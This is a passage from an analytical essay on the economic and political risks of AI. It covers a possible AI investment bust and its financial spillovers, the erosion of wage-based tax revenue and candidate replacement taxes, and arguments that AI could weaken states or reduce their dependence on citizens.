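The companies also have to invest before they know how large the payoff will be. If it turns out to be $700 billion, each company gets back $140 billion of the $160 billion it invested, and the five together lose $100 billion. In the BIS's own analysis, the sector's total payoff minus its investment shrinks as competition pushes spending up, and can turn negative in adverse scenarios. Shortages add to the problem because companies sign long contracts for scarce chips and electricity and must keep paying even if demand is lower than they expected.

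This account doesn't require anyone to be foolish about AI, which makes it more convincing than a story about mania. However, the textbook version assumes that the size of the market is fixed. If extra computing power made AI good enough to attract new customers, some of the extra spending would pay for itself. Customers might also benefit from a glut of computing power that ruined investors.

### Why shares could fall even if AI succeeds

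Five economists at the European Central Bank, writing in their own names and not the bank's, expect share prices to fall whether or not investors are being rational (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, *The AI boom*, 2026). They base this on research into earlier technological revolutions.

When a technology is new, its failure would hurt only a few companies, and investors can protect themselves by owning shares in others. They will pay a lot for a small chance of an enormous gain, which may partly explain why Nvidia's share price has risen 20-fold since 2022. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, its failure would damage almost everything investors own, so they demand a higher return for taking the risk, which means paying less for the same profits. For example, a share that pays $5 a year indefinitely is worth $100 to someone who wants a 5% return. If the payment rises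 to $6 but the investor now wants 7%, the share is worth only about $86.

If investors are also overconfident, prices can fall further. But Andersson and colleagues accept that very strong profit growth could outweigh the effect, and that nobody can know the timing in advance. Prices might double before they fall and still end up higher than today. Their argument is a good reason to prepare for a correction, but it is little help in predicting one for 2027.

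### How the losses would spread

A fall in share prices becomes a financial crisis only if it damages lenders. If AI revenue came in well below plan, lenders would probably pull back first from the neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing power, because they carry more debt and earn less than the hyperscalers. Something similar happened on a small scale in October 2026, when worries about borrowing costs and the profitability of AI developers pushed down chip shares and the bonds of CoreWeave, an AI infrastructure provider. Two Australian data-centre companies also postponed their stock-market listings.

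Circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, would make the losses larger. Nvidia, for example, agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, one of the biggest buyers of its chips (Landymore, 2026, *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy*). If OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia would lose sales and the value of its stake at the same time.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has added up 14 such deals since 2023. Investors put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). Even if all of that funding went towards the commitments, another $450 billion would have to come from customers or new investors. A handful of companies hold most of the financing and have made most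 of the commitments, so the failure of one could matter a great deal.

Supplier finance is a legitimate practice. Car makers routinely lend to car buyers, and this works as long as the buyers have incomes. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent to their customers in the late 1990s, and lost heavily when those customers turned out to have too few paying users.

Construction stops when funding runs out, and the BIS is concerned about engineering and construction contractors, whose finances are comparatively weak. It also points to the outside developers that increasingly build data centres and lease them to hyperscalers. The leases are long but contain exit clauses, so a hyperscaler might be able to leave while the developer still owed money on the building. The parties disclose little about these deals, and the BIS sees a risk that borrowers have pledged the same asset to more than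 one lender. Exporters in Asia would lose orders too. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, largely because of AI.

A fall in share prices would hurt households through their savings. The value of American households' shares has more than doubled relative to their income since 2010. If a couple with $200,000 in shares lost half of that and cut their yearly spending by three cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $3,000 less a year. Euro-area households hold about €440 billion of US technology shares, mostly through funds and often without realising how concentrated their savings are. That is only about €1,250 per person, so the direct loss would be bearable. Andersson and colleagues worry more about the funds, which would have to sell other assets to repay savers who withdrew their money, pushing prices down further.

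An AI bust could spread through private credit to companies that have nothing to do with AI. Direct-lending funds, the main lenders in this market, have quadrupled their lending to the AI and information technology sectors in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. Some funds that take money from ordinary savers have already had to sell assets because so many savers wanted to withdraw. These funds have also promised many borrowers credit on demand. In a panic, borrowers would draw on that credit while savers were withdrawing, and a furniture maker that needed a new loan might find its usual lender had no money left. The BIS notes that smaller companies like this create a large share of jobs. Insurers and banks have ties to the same funds, and outsiders can't clearly see how exposed the banks are.

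The IMF's latest stress test covers a severe downturn in general. In that scenario, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. These banks would probably lend less and some would need new capital, but they would not have failed. The IMF still judges banks to be resilient overall.

### How much output a bust might cost

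The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes several scenarios alongside its main forecast. In the worst AI scenario, the technology or the profits from it fall far short of expectations and investors lose confidence. American investment and Asian exports fall, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reports that this would lower world growth in 2028 by as much as 1.3 percentage points. The IMF stresses that this scenario is not a forecast, and it doesn't say which scenario is most likely.

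If the world economy would otherwise have grown by 3.4% that year, the rate the IMF expects for 2027, it would instead grow by about 2.1%. That would mean recessions in some countries and millions of lost jobs. The slowdown would still be milder than in 2009, when world output shrank, and far less severe than a systemic collapse.

The possible gain is smaller than the possible loss. If AI investment earns high returns, world GDP would be 0.6% above the main forecast by 2029, according to 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). If growth were 1.3 points lower for a single year, output would be about 1.3% lower than otherwise, a loss roughly twice the size of that gain.

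A bust would also come at a bad time, because AI investment has been offsetting the damage from war in the Middle East and oil at more than $100 a barrel (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). But the IMF's main forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), so the danger lies in a sudden stop rather than a gradual slowdown.

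### Four earlier booms

The BIS compares the AI investment boom with four earlier ones. All four began with a real technological breakthrough, attracted more money than the returns could justify, and ended in a recession, but the recessions were very different.

| Boom | What failed | The downturn | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canals, 1830s | American states had borrowed for canals, railways and banks; eight had defaulted by 1842 | Banking panics in 1837 and 1839, then years of falling prices | A canal network, including some routes that builders finished later |
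| British railways, 1840s | Railway shares lost more than half their value; companies abandoned many planned lines | A financial crisis in 1847, which poor harvests made worse | About 6,000 miles of track by 1850, roughly three times the total before the boom |
| Electrification, late 1920s | Heavily indebted holding companies that owned American utilities | The Great Depression, in which US output fell by more than a quarter | Power stations and transmission lines |
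| Internet and telecoms, late 1990s | Internet start-ups and telecoms companies such as WorldCom | A mild recession in 2001 | Fibre-optic cables that later carried cheap internet traffic |

The technology explains little of this variation. Electricity was at least as useful as the internet, yet its boom was followed by the Depression, which became so deep largely because thousands of banks failed and governments were slow to respond. The internet boom relied less on debt. The AI boom looked similar while hyperscalers were paying with their own cash, but the resemblance weakens as they build more data centres on credit. The BIS chose four booms that ended badly, so the comparison can't show how often booms end that way.

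An AI bust would probably leave behind less of lasting use than the Victorian railway bust did. Railway investors lost their money, but trains still use the embankments and tunnels they funded. A data centre's buildings and power connections can also last for decades, but chips make up much of its cost and become outdated within a few years. The AI models would survive, as would the knowledge of how to build them.

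### What could contain the damage

The best argument against alarm is that the biggest spenders are rich. Moody's chief credit officer, Atsi Sheth, says the hyperscalers entered this boom with plenty of cash. A company like Google or Microsoft could write off a failed data centre and still pay its lenders, so its shareholders would bear the loss. This argument doesn't apply to neoclouds, developers or contractors, and it weakens as the hyperscalers use up their cash.

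Earnings at the companies driving the boom have also grown exceptionally fast, as Vamvakidis and Wu acknowledge. But some of those profits come from the boom itself. When a hyperscaler buys a billion dollars' worth of chips, the chip maker records the sale immediately, while the hyperscaler spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chips. The two companies' combined profits therefore look high while building continues, and would fall if it stopped. Revenue from customers outside the AI industry is much better evidence that the investment is sound.

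Central banks could cut interest rates, as the Federal Reserve did in 2001, when it lowered its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75%. They have less freedom to do so now. The IMF expects world inflation of 4.7% in 2026, and when the BIS published its report in June, markets expected the US, the euro area and Britain to raise rates. Andersson and colleagues think central banks and governments have markedly less room to cut rates or spend public money than they had after the dotcom crash.

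That may be slightly too gloomy, because a bust would reduce inflation. Data centres compete with other buyers for electricity, builders and equipment, so some of those prices would fall when construction stopped. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to expand what the economy can produce over the long run without necessarily raising inflation, though he says the short run could be bumpy. A central bank would face the hardest choice if the bust came while expensive oil was still pushing prices up.

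### Why a bust might protect some jobs

A bust would probably slow the loss of jobs to AI. Investors have been covering part of the cost of developing and running AI, and if they stopped, AI companies would have to raise prices or train fewer models. Employers would also have less to spend on AI, which might outweigh their tendency to automate in recessions.

Rapid displacement of workers would help to pay for the data centres. Equipment that costs $1 trillion and stays useful for five years has to earn $200 billion a year to recover that cost, before electricity, staff and interest. If the whole $200 billion came from replacing office workers, at $20,000 a year for each job, AI would have to replace ten million of them. Much of the revenue will come from people who use AI in jobs they keep, so fewer jobs would have to be replaced. Still, if AI were replacing workers fast enough to threaten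 total demand in the economy, most data centres would probably be busy and their lenders would be getting paid. The main exception is a price war between AI companies, which could leave busy data centres earning too little to repay their lenders.

Private lenders can lose money in either case. Loans to software companies, like those in Citrini's scenario, may default if AI works so well that customers stop needing the software, while loans to data centres may default if AI earns too little. A fund that holds both kinds is less likely to lose on all its loans at once than a fund that holds only one.

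Any protection that a crash gave jobs might not last. After the telecoms crash, new owners bought fibre-optic networks for a fraction of what they had cost to build, and could offer capacity cheaply because they had little debt to repay. Someone who bought a bankrupt data centre for 30 cents on the dollar could likewise sell AI computing cheaply. Job displacement might then pick up again within a few years, before households and lenders had recovered from the crash.

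## Could governments lose the revenue they need to respond?

A government that wants to replace lost wages with public money has to tax or borrow, and most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. These are shares of all tax revenue in 2023, from *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) by the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries.

| | Personal income tax | Social security contributions | Corporate income tax | Value-added tax |
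|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 26.4% | 38.4% | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| United States | 40.0% | 23.5% | 8.6% | none |
| United Kingdom | 30.2% | 19.1% | 9.7% | 20.6% |
| OECD average | 23.7% | 25.5% | 11.9% | 20.5% |

The first two columns add up to about 65% of revenue in Germany, 64% in the US and 49% in the UK. These totals somewhat overstate dependence on wages, because people also pay income tax on dividends, rents and pensions. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, puts taxes on labour at about two-thirds of US federal revenue.

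Wages are easy to tax because employers report them and withhold the tax before paying workers, and because a nurse, for example, can't move a job to a tax haven. Many countries also fund pensions and unemployment insurance from contributions on pay. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) warns that ageing populations are already putting pressure on this funding.

When AI displaces workers, governments lose tax revenue and spend more on benefits. In 2025, taxes took an average of 35.1% of the cost of employing a single worker on the average wage in OECD countries, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). At that rate, if a job costs an employer €60,000 a year, about €21,000 goes to the state. If the worker is laid off and receives €18,000 in benefits, the public budget is about €39,000 worse off, minus any tax on the money the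 employer saves. Wenger expects AI to displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years and to hit highly paid workers such as lawyers and software developers hardest. These workers pay far more tax than most people, so the loss of revenue would be disproportionately large.

### The IMF's scenario exercise

In December 2025 the IMF and the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, a research group at the University of Virginia, held a workshop on what AI could do to the world economy. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into small groups to work through two five-year scenarios. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

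Both scenarios assume that by the early 2030s AI will be able to do a wide range of mental and manual work. In the baseline, regulation, public resistance and shortages of infrastructure and skills make adoption gradual and uneven. Licences and unions protect many older workers, while younger ones are more likely to lose out. In the "runaway diffusion" scenario, little slows adoption, automation spreads across the whole economy, and a few large AI firms gain a great deal of economic power.

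The participants expected income-tax revenue to shrink, especially in the runaway scenario, even if people who kept their jobs earned more. They thought higher corporate taxes might make up only part of the loss, because capital can move abroad and countries compete to offer low rates. They also expected social insurance tied to employment to work less well as jobs became scarce. For example, a graduate who never finds a first job may have paid no contributions and so have no claim. The participants wanted benefits that depended less on formal work and that governments could expand quickly, but existing debts would limit what governments could afford.

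The published account doesn't quantify these effects, and the organisers told participants to assume that the technology would succeed. The exercise is useful evidence of what specialists consider fragile in public finance, but it can't show how likely the runaway scenario is.

A Bloomberg feature from July 2026, which opens with the same workshop, drew a much darker conclusion. According to a Russian summary, Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Bloomberg описал сценарий "конца света" из-за ИИ, о котором никто не говорит* (2026), Bloomberg argued that falling income-tax revenue is more likely than killer robots to end civilisation as we know it. It said lower revenue, rising costs and years of uncertainty might cause decades of instability, possibly enough to bring down governments. Its historical example is the Industrial Revolution, which drove peasants off the land and led governments to rely on taxing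 wages, amid a series of political upheavals. The example is a poor precedent for a revenue crisis, because industrialisation gave governments more wages to tax.

### How much growth would make up for lost wages

Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. The state taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 15%, so it collects 15 + 6 = 21. If labour's share falls to 40% and total income stays the same, it collects 10 + 9 = 19. The state now gets 19% of national income, so to collect 21 again it needs income to rise to:

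21 / 0.19 = 110.5

At 2% growth a year, that takes about five years. If the state also has to pay 5 in new benefits, it needs 26, so income must reach about 137 (26 / 0.19), which takes about sixteen years.

The result depends on the gap between the two tax rates. The 15% matches an estimate for US capital income from AI in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). The paper assumes a tax rate of 10% on new investments that only just cover their financing costs and 28% on other capital income, then reduces the 19% average to 15% to allow for evasion. Other economists have estimated that US equipment and software face a rate of only about 5%, but Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, argues that comparing such rates with taxes on wages is misleading, partly because employers can deduct wages in full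 in the year they pay them. In the example, income would have to grow by 31% to restore revenue if capital were taxed at 5%, but by less than 5% if it were taxed at 20%.

In the example, the state loses 25 cents in tax for each dollar of lost wages, and replacing that takes $1.67 of extra capital income. Revenue therefore falls only if workers' total pay shrinks. If their pay stayed the same and owners of capital received all the growth, labour's share would fall but the state would still collect more.

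This helps explain why US forecasts are less alarming than Bloomberg's account. In Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario, GDP after thirty years is 35% higher than it would be without the AI boom, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Unemployment is two percentage points higher, and the share of adults in the labour force is four points lower. Federal debt still reaches only 126% of GDP, compared with 175% without the boom. If well-paid workers shared in the gains, debt would be about 81% of GDP, because the government would collect more tax on the same growth.

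However, the US forecasts may be too optimistic about spending. In Dynan and colleagues' mildest scenario, debt falls by 39% of GDP, and 30 points of that come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, pensions already being paid rise with prices, not wages. Higher revenue relative to GDP contributes only 2 points. Dynan and colleagues think some of the improvement may not happen, since Congress has usually let much of this spending grow in line with GDP. Similarly, in the worked example, the state collects 21 again when income reaches 110.5, but if public salaries and pensions have also risen by 10.5%, it can no longer afford everything it used to provide.

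Over a shorter period, the revenue gains look modest. In modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale, rapid AI growth raises federal revenue by $216 billion in 2030, about a tenth of that year's forecast deficit (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). The gain would be about twice as large if labour's share of income held steady (TaxProf Blog, *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, 2026). Supporting displaced workers also uses up much of the benefit. The think tank Third Way cites another Yale estimate in which AI reduces the deficit by 1.6% of GDP, or by only 0.8% after allowing for harm to the labour market.

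The same problem could arise outside the US. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, point out that most OECD countries tax wages significantly more heavily than capital income. They warn that the gap between productivity gains and tax revenue could be larger than most governments' budget plans allow for. The Windfall Trust, which helped design the IMF exercise, published their analysis.

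The think tank ITIF (2026) argues that governments should help AI spread through the economy instead of redesigning the tax system on the assumption that AI will permanently destroy labour income. The worked example gives this view some support, since growth of about 2.4% would offset the revenue lost if labour's share of income fell from 60% to 55%. This is a good reason to doubt that revenue will collapse suddenly. But the calculation leaves out spending on new benefits, which could strain a budget even while revenue was rising.

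These estimates mostly assume that lost wages become someone else's taxable income. If competition forced AI companies to sell close to cost, much of the savings on wages would go to customers as lower prices. Price and Suresh (2026) warn in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* that corporate tax receipts could then fall along with income tax. Lower prices would make schools and hospitals cheaper to run, but they would not reduce what the government owed on its existing debt.

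### Why interest rates could rise before growth does

If people expect AI to make them richer, they may save less and spend more now. Companies that expect high returns want to borrow for data centres and power stations. With more demand for loans and less saving to fund them, real interest rates (rates after inflation) can rise years before the extra growth arrives. Barhoumi and colleagues consider such a rise especially dangerous for heavily indebted states.

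If real interest rates rose by two percentage points, a country with debt of 120% of GDP would eventually pay an extra 2.4% of GDP a year in interest, while a country with debt of 40% would pay an extra 0.8%. The cost would build up as each government replaced its maturing bonds. If a fifth of the debt matured each year, the first country's extra annual interest would reach about 0.5% of GDP after one year and 1.4% after three.

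If GDP growth also rose by two points, the debt would be no harder to carry. But it would be harder to carry if growth came late or mostly in other countries. Investors can lend across borders, so a country with few AI companies might have to pay higher rates even if its own growth hadn't risen. Debt is above 100% of annual output in most rich economies, according to Reuters' *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*, so many of them are exposed to this risk.

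*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the US deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036. But higher interest rates, longer lives, more claims for income support, a shift from wages to capital income, and an AI arms race could together cancel more than half of that gain. In April 2026, the IMF reported little sign in real interest rates that markets expected extremely fast growth.

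The US government could probably borrow to cover lost revenue for several years. American states and cities have to keep their operating budgets nearly balanced, so they would need to cut services or raise taxes much sooner.

### When the profits are abroad

The IMF exercise found that the loss of tax revenue would be worst in countries that mainly buy AI services from elsewhere. Suppose Portuguese companies replace clerks who earned €30 million in total with AI that costs €10 million from an American supplier. At the tax rates in the worked example, Portugal loses €7.5 million in tax on wages and gains €3 million in tax on the €20 million the companies save. If the supplier has no serious rivals and charges €25 million, the companies save only €5 million, so Portugal gains €0.75 million, while another country taxes the supplier's profit.

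A country that does office work for foreign customers could lose even more. If an American bank replaced a call centre abroad with AI, the bank would keep the savings, and the country that lost the wages might get nothing. A government's revenue can depend heavily on where companies book their profits. Many American technology companies book profits in Ireland, where corporate tax provides 21.5% of revenue, nearly twice the OECD average.

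The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher minimum tax rates for the most profitable digital companies, building on an OECD corporate tax agreement. Companies would then gain less by moving profits to low-tax countries. But the countries that attract those profits would have good reason to resist the proposal, and Portugal would gain only if the agreement also gave it a share of the revenue.

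### Which taxes could replace the lost revenue

Governments have several alternatives to taxing wages. The times in this table are rough, and start once a government has the votes.

| Remedy | Possible revenue | How people could avoid it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes on profits and capital gains | Large if AI is very profitable | Move profits abroad or delay selling shares | Months |
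| Tax on consumption | Large and fairly steady | Delay spending or spend abroad | Months where a VAT exists, years elsewhere |
| Tax on computing power | Small compared with taxes on wages | Rent computing power abroad | A year or more |
| Tax on windfall profits | Uncertain, and little if competition is strong | Move profits abroad or report higher costs | A year or more |
| Public ownership of AI shares | Small at first, possibly large later | Difficult for companies the state part-owns | Years to build up |

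The most direct response is to tax capital more. Price and Suresh estimate that US corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. US companies' pre-tax earnings rose by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (2026). But corporate tax brings in only 8.6% of US tax revenue, compared with 40% from personal income tax, so doubling corporate tax receipts would replace only about a fifth of the revenue from personal income tax.

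Higher taxes on capital can also discourage investment or drive it abroad, and ITIF fears that such taxes would reduce spending on research. The economist Kenneth Rogoff adds that capital becomes harder to tax as wealth becomes more concentrated and politically powerful, which is a reason to raise these taxes before AI makes its owners much richer. OpenAI has itself called on governments to tax automated labour and returns on capital from AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*.

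*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes relying more on consumption taxes first and taxing the most advanced AI systems directly only later. The US has no value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax collected at each stage of production. A US VAT that raised the OECD average would bring in 6.8% of GDP, slightly more than the current deficit. A VAT also suits countries like Portugal because it taxes what people buy there, wherever the seller books its profits. But displaced workers would pay it too, so they would need a rebate. Wealthy owners, who save much of their income, would pay little until they spent those savings.

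A tax on computing power would raise far less. A 10% US tax on the roughly $800 billion that the largest cloud companies plan to invest this year would raise about $80 billion, even if none of them cut back or moved abroad. That is less than 4% of the federal deficit forecast for 2030. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel criticize lawmakers for choosing between such taxes before deciding what the taxes should achieve. A charge on data centres could compensate the towns around them, and a tax on automated jobs could discourage excessive layoffs, but neither is a convincing replacement for income tax.

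A windfall tax applies only to profits above what investors need to make a project worthwhile. In principle, it can raise money without stopping useful investment, but competition can leave little to tax. In the earlier example, five companies spend $800 billion competing for $1 trillion. That leaves $200 billion in profit, so a 50% tax would collect at most $100 billion. If the payoff were $700 billion, the tax would collect nothing.

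Competition also makes it harder to fund a basic income from AI profits. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) models a basic income worth 11% of GDP in an economy where no new jobs appear. If the public receives 15% of AI profits, AI has to be five to six times as productive as existing automation to fund that income. Raising the public's share to 33% lowers the requirement to about three times, while strong competition raises it considerably.

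Governments could also own part of the AI companies. Dynan and colleagues point out that companies avoid tax to leave more money for shareholders, so a government that owned shares would benefit too. Selling the shares would be politically harder than cutting a tax rate. But a fund holding these shares would have to be enormous to replace wages on its own. Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, it would need $125 trillion, roughly four times US GDP.

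Share prices already reflect the profits investors expect, so a government that bought shares at market prices would earn an unusually high return only if AI did better than expected. It could instead require companies to pay a one-off tax in shares. Either way, the shares would offer some protection if profits soared while wages fell. But in an AI bust, they would lose value just as tax revenue was falling.

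## Could AI make states too weak to govern, or free them from needing their citizens?

Even a government that replaced its lost tax revenue could lose control if companies, criminals and ordinary citizens gained new abilities from AI faster than the state did. The opposite danger is that states and companies could earn so much from AI that they would have little reason to look after most people.

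### When private actors outrun the state

*The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a short commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave an early warning that AI could make states too weak to govern. It argues that once AI is better than every human expert, companies could copy it into billions of artificial workers, and 5,000 years of economic history might pass in a couple of months. The upheaval could bring down states before anyone has built a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. People would then have lost the institutions they need to manage this more dangerous technology.

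The commentary's figure of a couple of months is hard to defend. It relies on a standard growth model in which doubling both labour and capital doubles output, and the commentary concedes that capital would be the limit. If labour receives 60% of income, the usual form of that model implies that ten times as many workers with the same buildings and machines would produce only about four times as much (10 to the power 0.6). Further growth would have to wait for new power stations and factories. But the point about the order of events doesn't depend on such speed, because courts and tax offices could also fall behind over ten years.

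In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, the economist Samuel Hammond illustrates how this might happen by imagining that everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could get used to being seen, line their homes with something the glasses can't penetrate, or have the state inspect everyone's glasses. Agreeing not to use the glasses wouldn't work, since anyone who kept the agreement would still be visible to anyone who broke it. AI gives people many powers like this, and a few people who misuse them can change the rules for everyone. For example, after nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, all air passengers had to accept much stricter searches.

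Hammond expects liberal governments to fall behind partly because companies adopt AI faster and partly because constitutions limit how the state may use it. Suppose AI could detect lies almost perfectly from a person's face. The American constitution protects suspects from self-incrimination, so the police might be unable to use the technology. But an employer could secretly film a job interview and check the footage for lies, and the existing ban on lie detectors at work would be almost impossible to enforce.

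In Hammond's timeline for the United States, which runs into the 2040s, new medicines are stuck in the approval process by the mid-2030s and patients buy them on grey markets. AI accountants make their clients' affairs so complicated that the tax authority can audit very few of them. Companies sell what public bodies fail to provide. Uber and Lyft did much the same in New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to 10% in five years and private platforms took over much of the job of policing drivers. By 2040 many cities have turned themselves into company towns with checkpoints, and militias rob people who live outside them. Hammond thinks the country would be a failed state without these enclaves.

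AI could weaken a state by overwhelming its courts. Suppose a court can decide 10,000 cases a year and receives 9,000. If AI makes suing so cheap that filings triple to 27,000, the backlog grows by 17,000 a year, and after three years a new case waits about five years. Large companies would move to private arbitration, as they do in Hammond's timeline, while a tenant trying to recover a deposit might give up. But the court could use AI too. If it decided twice as many cases, the backlog would grow by only 7,000 a year, and if it decided three times as many, there would be no backlog.

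The forecast therefore depends on a gap in adoption, which Hammond assumes. The timeline shows what happens if the US government changes little or not at all. There is some evidence that public bodies do struggle with adoption. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe a tax department that tried out fraud-detection software. The software correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. But the department acted against them slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for doing so.

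### The narrow corridor

A state can also become too strong. Bullock and colleagues draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies survive only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally powerful. Society's power is people's ability to organise and push back, for example through unions, newspapers and elections. Acemoglu and Robinson call a state too weak to keep order or protect rights an "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state, and one that is too strong a "despotic Leviathan". Both sides keep trying to gain power, so a country stays in the corridor only if each keeps up with the other.

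*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI models to rate the strength of state and society in different countries over time. Britain stays inside the corridor throughout, with state and society growing stronger together. China leaves it for despotism after 1949 and Iran after 1979, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo ends with low scores for both. The ratings largely match Acemoglu and Robinson's classification, but this only weakly supports the theory, because the models may have learned the classification from their book.

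AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Governments grow when it becomes easier to keep watch over people. Hammond cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that railways and the telegraph helped the American federal bureaucracy expand in the nineteenth century because politicians could check on distant officials. AI could watch every street camera at once. Human drivers often roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and the police mostly let it pass. In 2022, the American road-safety regulator made Tesla recall driving software that did the same. Bullock and colleagues worry about a state that could enforce every minor rule against everyone in this way.

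Citizens could also use AI to hide from the state, with false identities or complicated financial structures. AI could either weaken or strengthen tax enforcement. In Hammond's timeline, audits collapse, but the later paper, which Hammond co-wrote, describes how they could improve. The American tax authority's automated system selects many low earners who claim a particular tax credit for audit, because their returns are simple enough for basic software. Better AI could examine the more complicated returns of the rich.

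A period of disorder could also end in despotism. Hammond expects governments to be tempted by totalitarian controls if they see AI as a threat to their authority. Countries with strong legal limits on surveillance seem more exposed to disorder and less exposed to despotism than countries without them.

Work also affects this balance. Bullock and colleagues cite the political scientist Sam van Noort's argument that factory employment strengthened ordinary people against their rulers by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Workers can stop a factory by striking only if it can't run without them. If AI did most of the work, society could therefore lose much of its power even if the state did nothing.

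### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, build a whole theory on this loss of bargaining power. Their argument has roughly six premises:

1. States and companies look after people because people earn them money or can remove them from power.
2. AI will become cheaper and better than people at nearly all work.
3. States and companies will then get their income from AI and the businesses that supply it.
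4. Spending on schools, wages and safety nets will therefore no longer pay for itself.
5. People without valuable work will be too weak to insist on it.
6. In the long run, states and companies do what their incentives reward.

It follows that most people will lose their living standards and their influence unless someone changes the incentives. Drago and Laine think this can be done and spend much of the book explaining how.

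The first and fourth premises are easiest to see in education. Suppose it costs a state $150,000 to educate an engineer, who then pays $400,000 more in tax over a career than someone without the training. The state has a good financial reason to fund that education. If AI does the engineering instead, an AI company pays the tax whether or not the state trains engineers. Drago and Laine use this argument to answer the common reply that parents will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but a state that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for teachers.

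The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff first and then to automate more senior jobs. They imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. They accept that robots are further off. If people were still needed for a third of all work, including nursing and electrical repairs, a state would still want a healthy and educated population, and the argument would be much weaker.

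Drago and Laine support their sixth premise with a historical example from McInnes and colleagues, who argue that competition forces states to adopt whatever form of society new technology makes strongest. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have weapons made of it, and they dominated. Iron was common enough to arm large armies, and power spread to more people. By the same reasoning, a country that taxed its AI companies heavily to fund a basic income could fall behind one that didn't.

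The argument is weakest where people can vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. This shows that people can keep political influence after they stop earning wages. The example is only partly reassuring, because pensioners also have children whose work the state needs and who expect to grow old themselves, and no democracy has yet had a majority of voters whose work nobody needed.

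### Is AI income like oil income?

Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a natural resource instead of from taxing their citizens. A ruler who can sell oil has less need for educated taxpayers. Many of these countries suffer from the "resource curse", meaning they grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

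However, the size of a state's income alone doesn't determine how its people fare. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which gave some rulers a reason to buy support with public services.

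Drago and Laine reply that AI would remove this reason too, since surveillance could expose plots early and drones could defeat an uprising. A ruler who had built hospitals out of fear could then stop funding them. This is plausible, but it makes their theory depend on automated policing as well as automated work.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a less convincing example of a rich state that ignores its people. The country has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, and almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But minerals bring in no money until they are mined, and the country has suffered long wars under a state that controls little. It is at least as good an example of the absent Leviathan.

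Norway is the most important test. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved enough of the money that its national fund holds more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that when companies found the oil, the country had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. It had honest officials, a working legal system and a press that scrutinized the government. Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already quite democratic did not.

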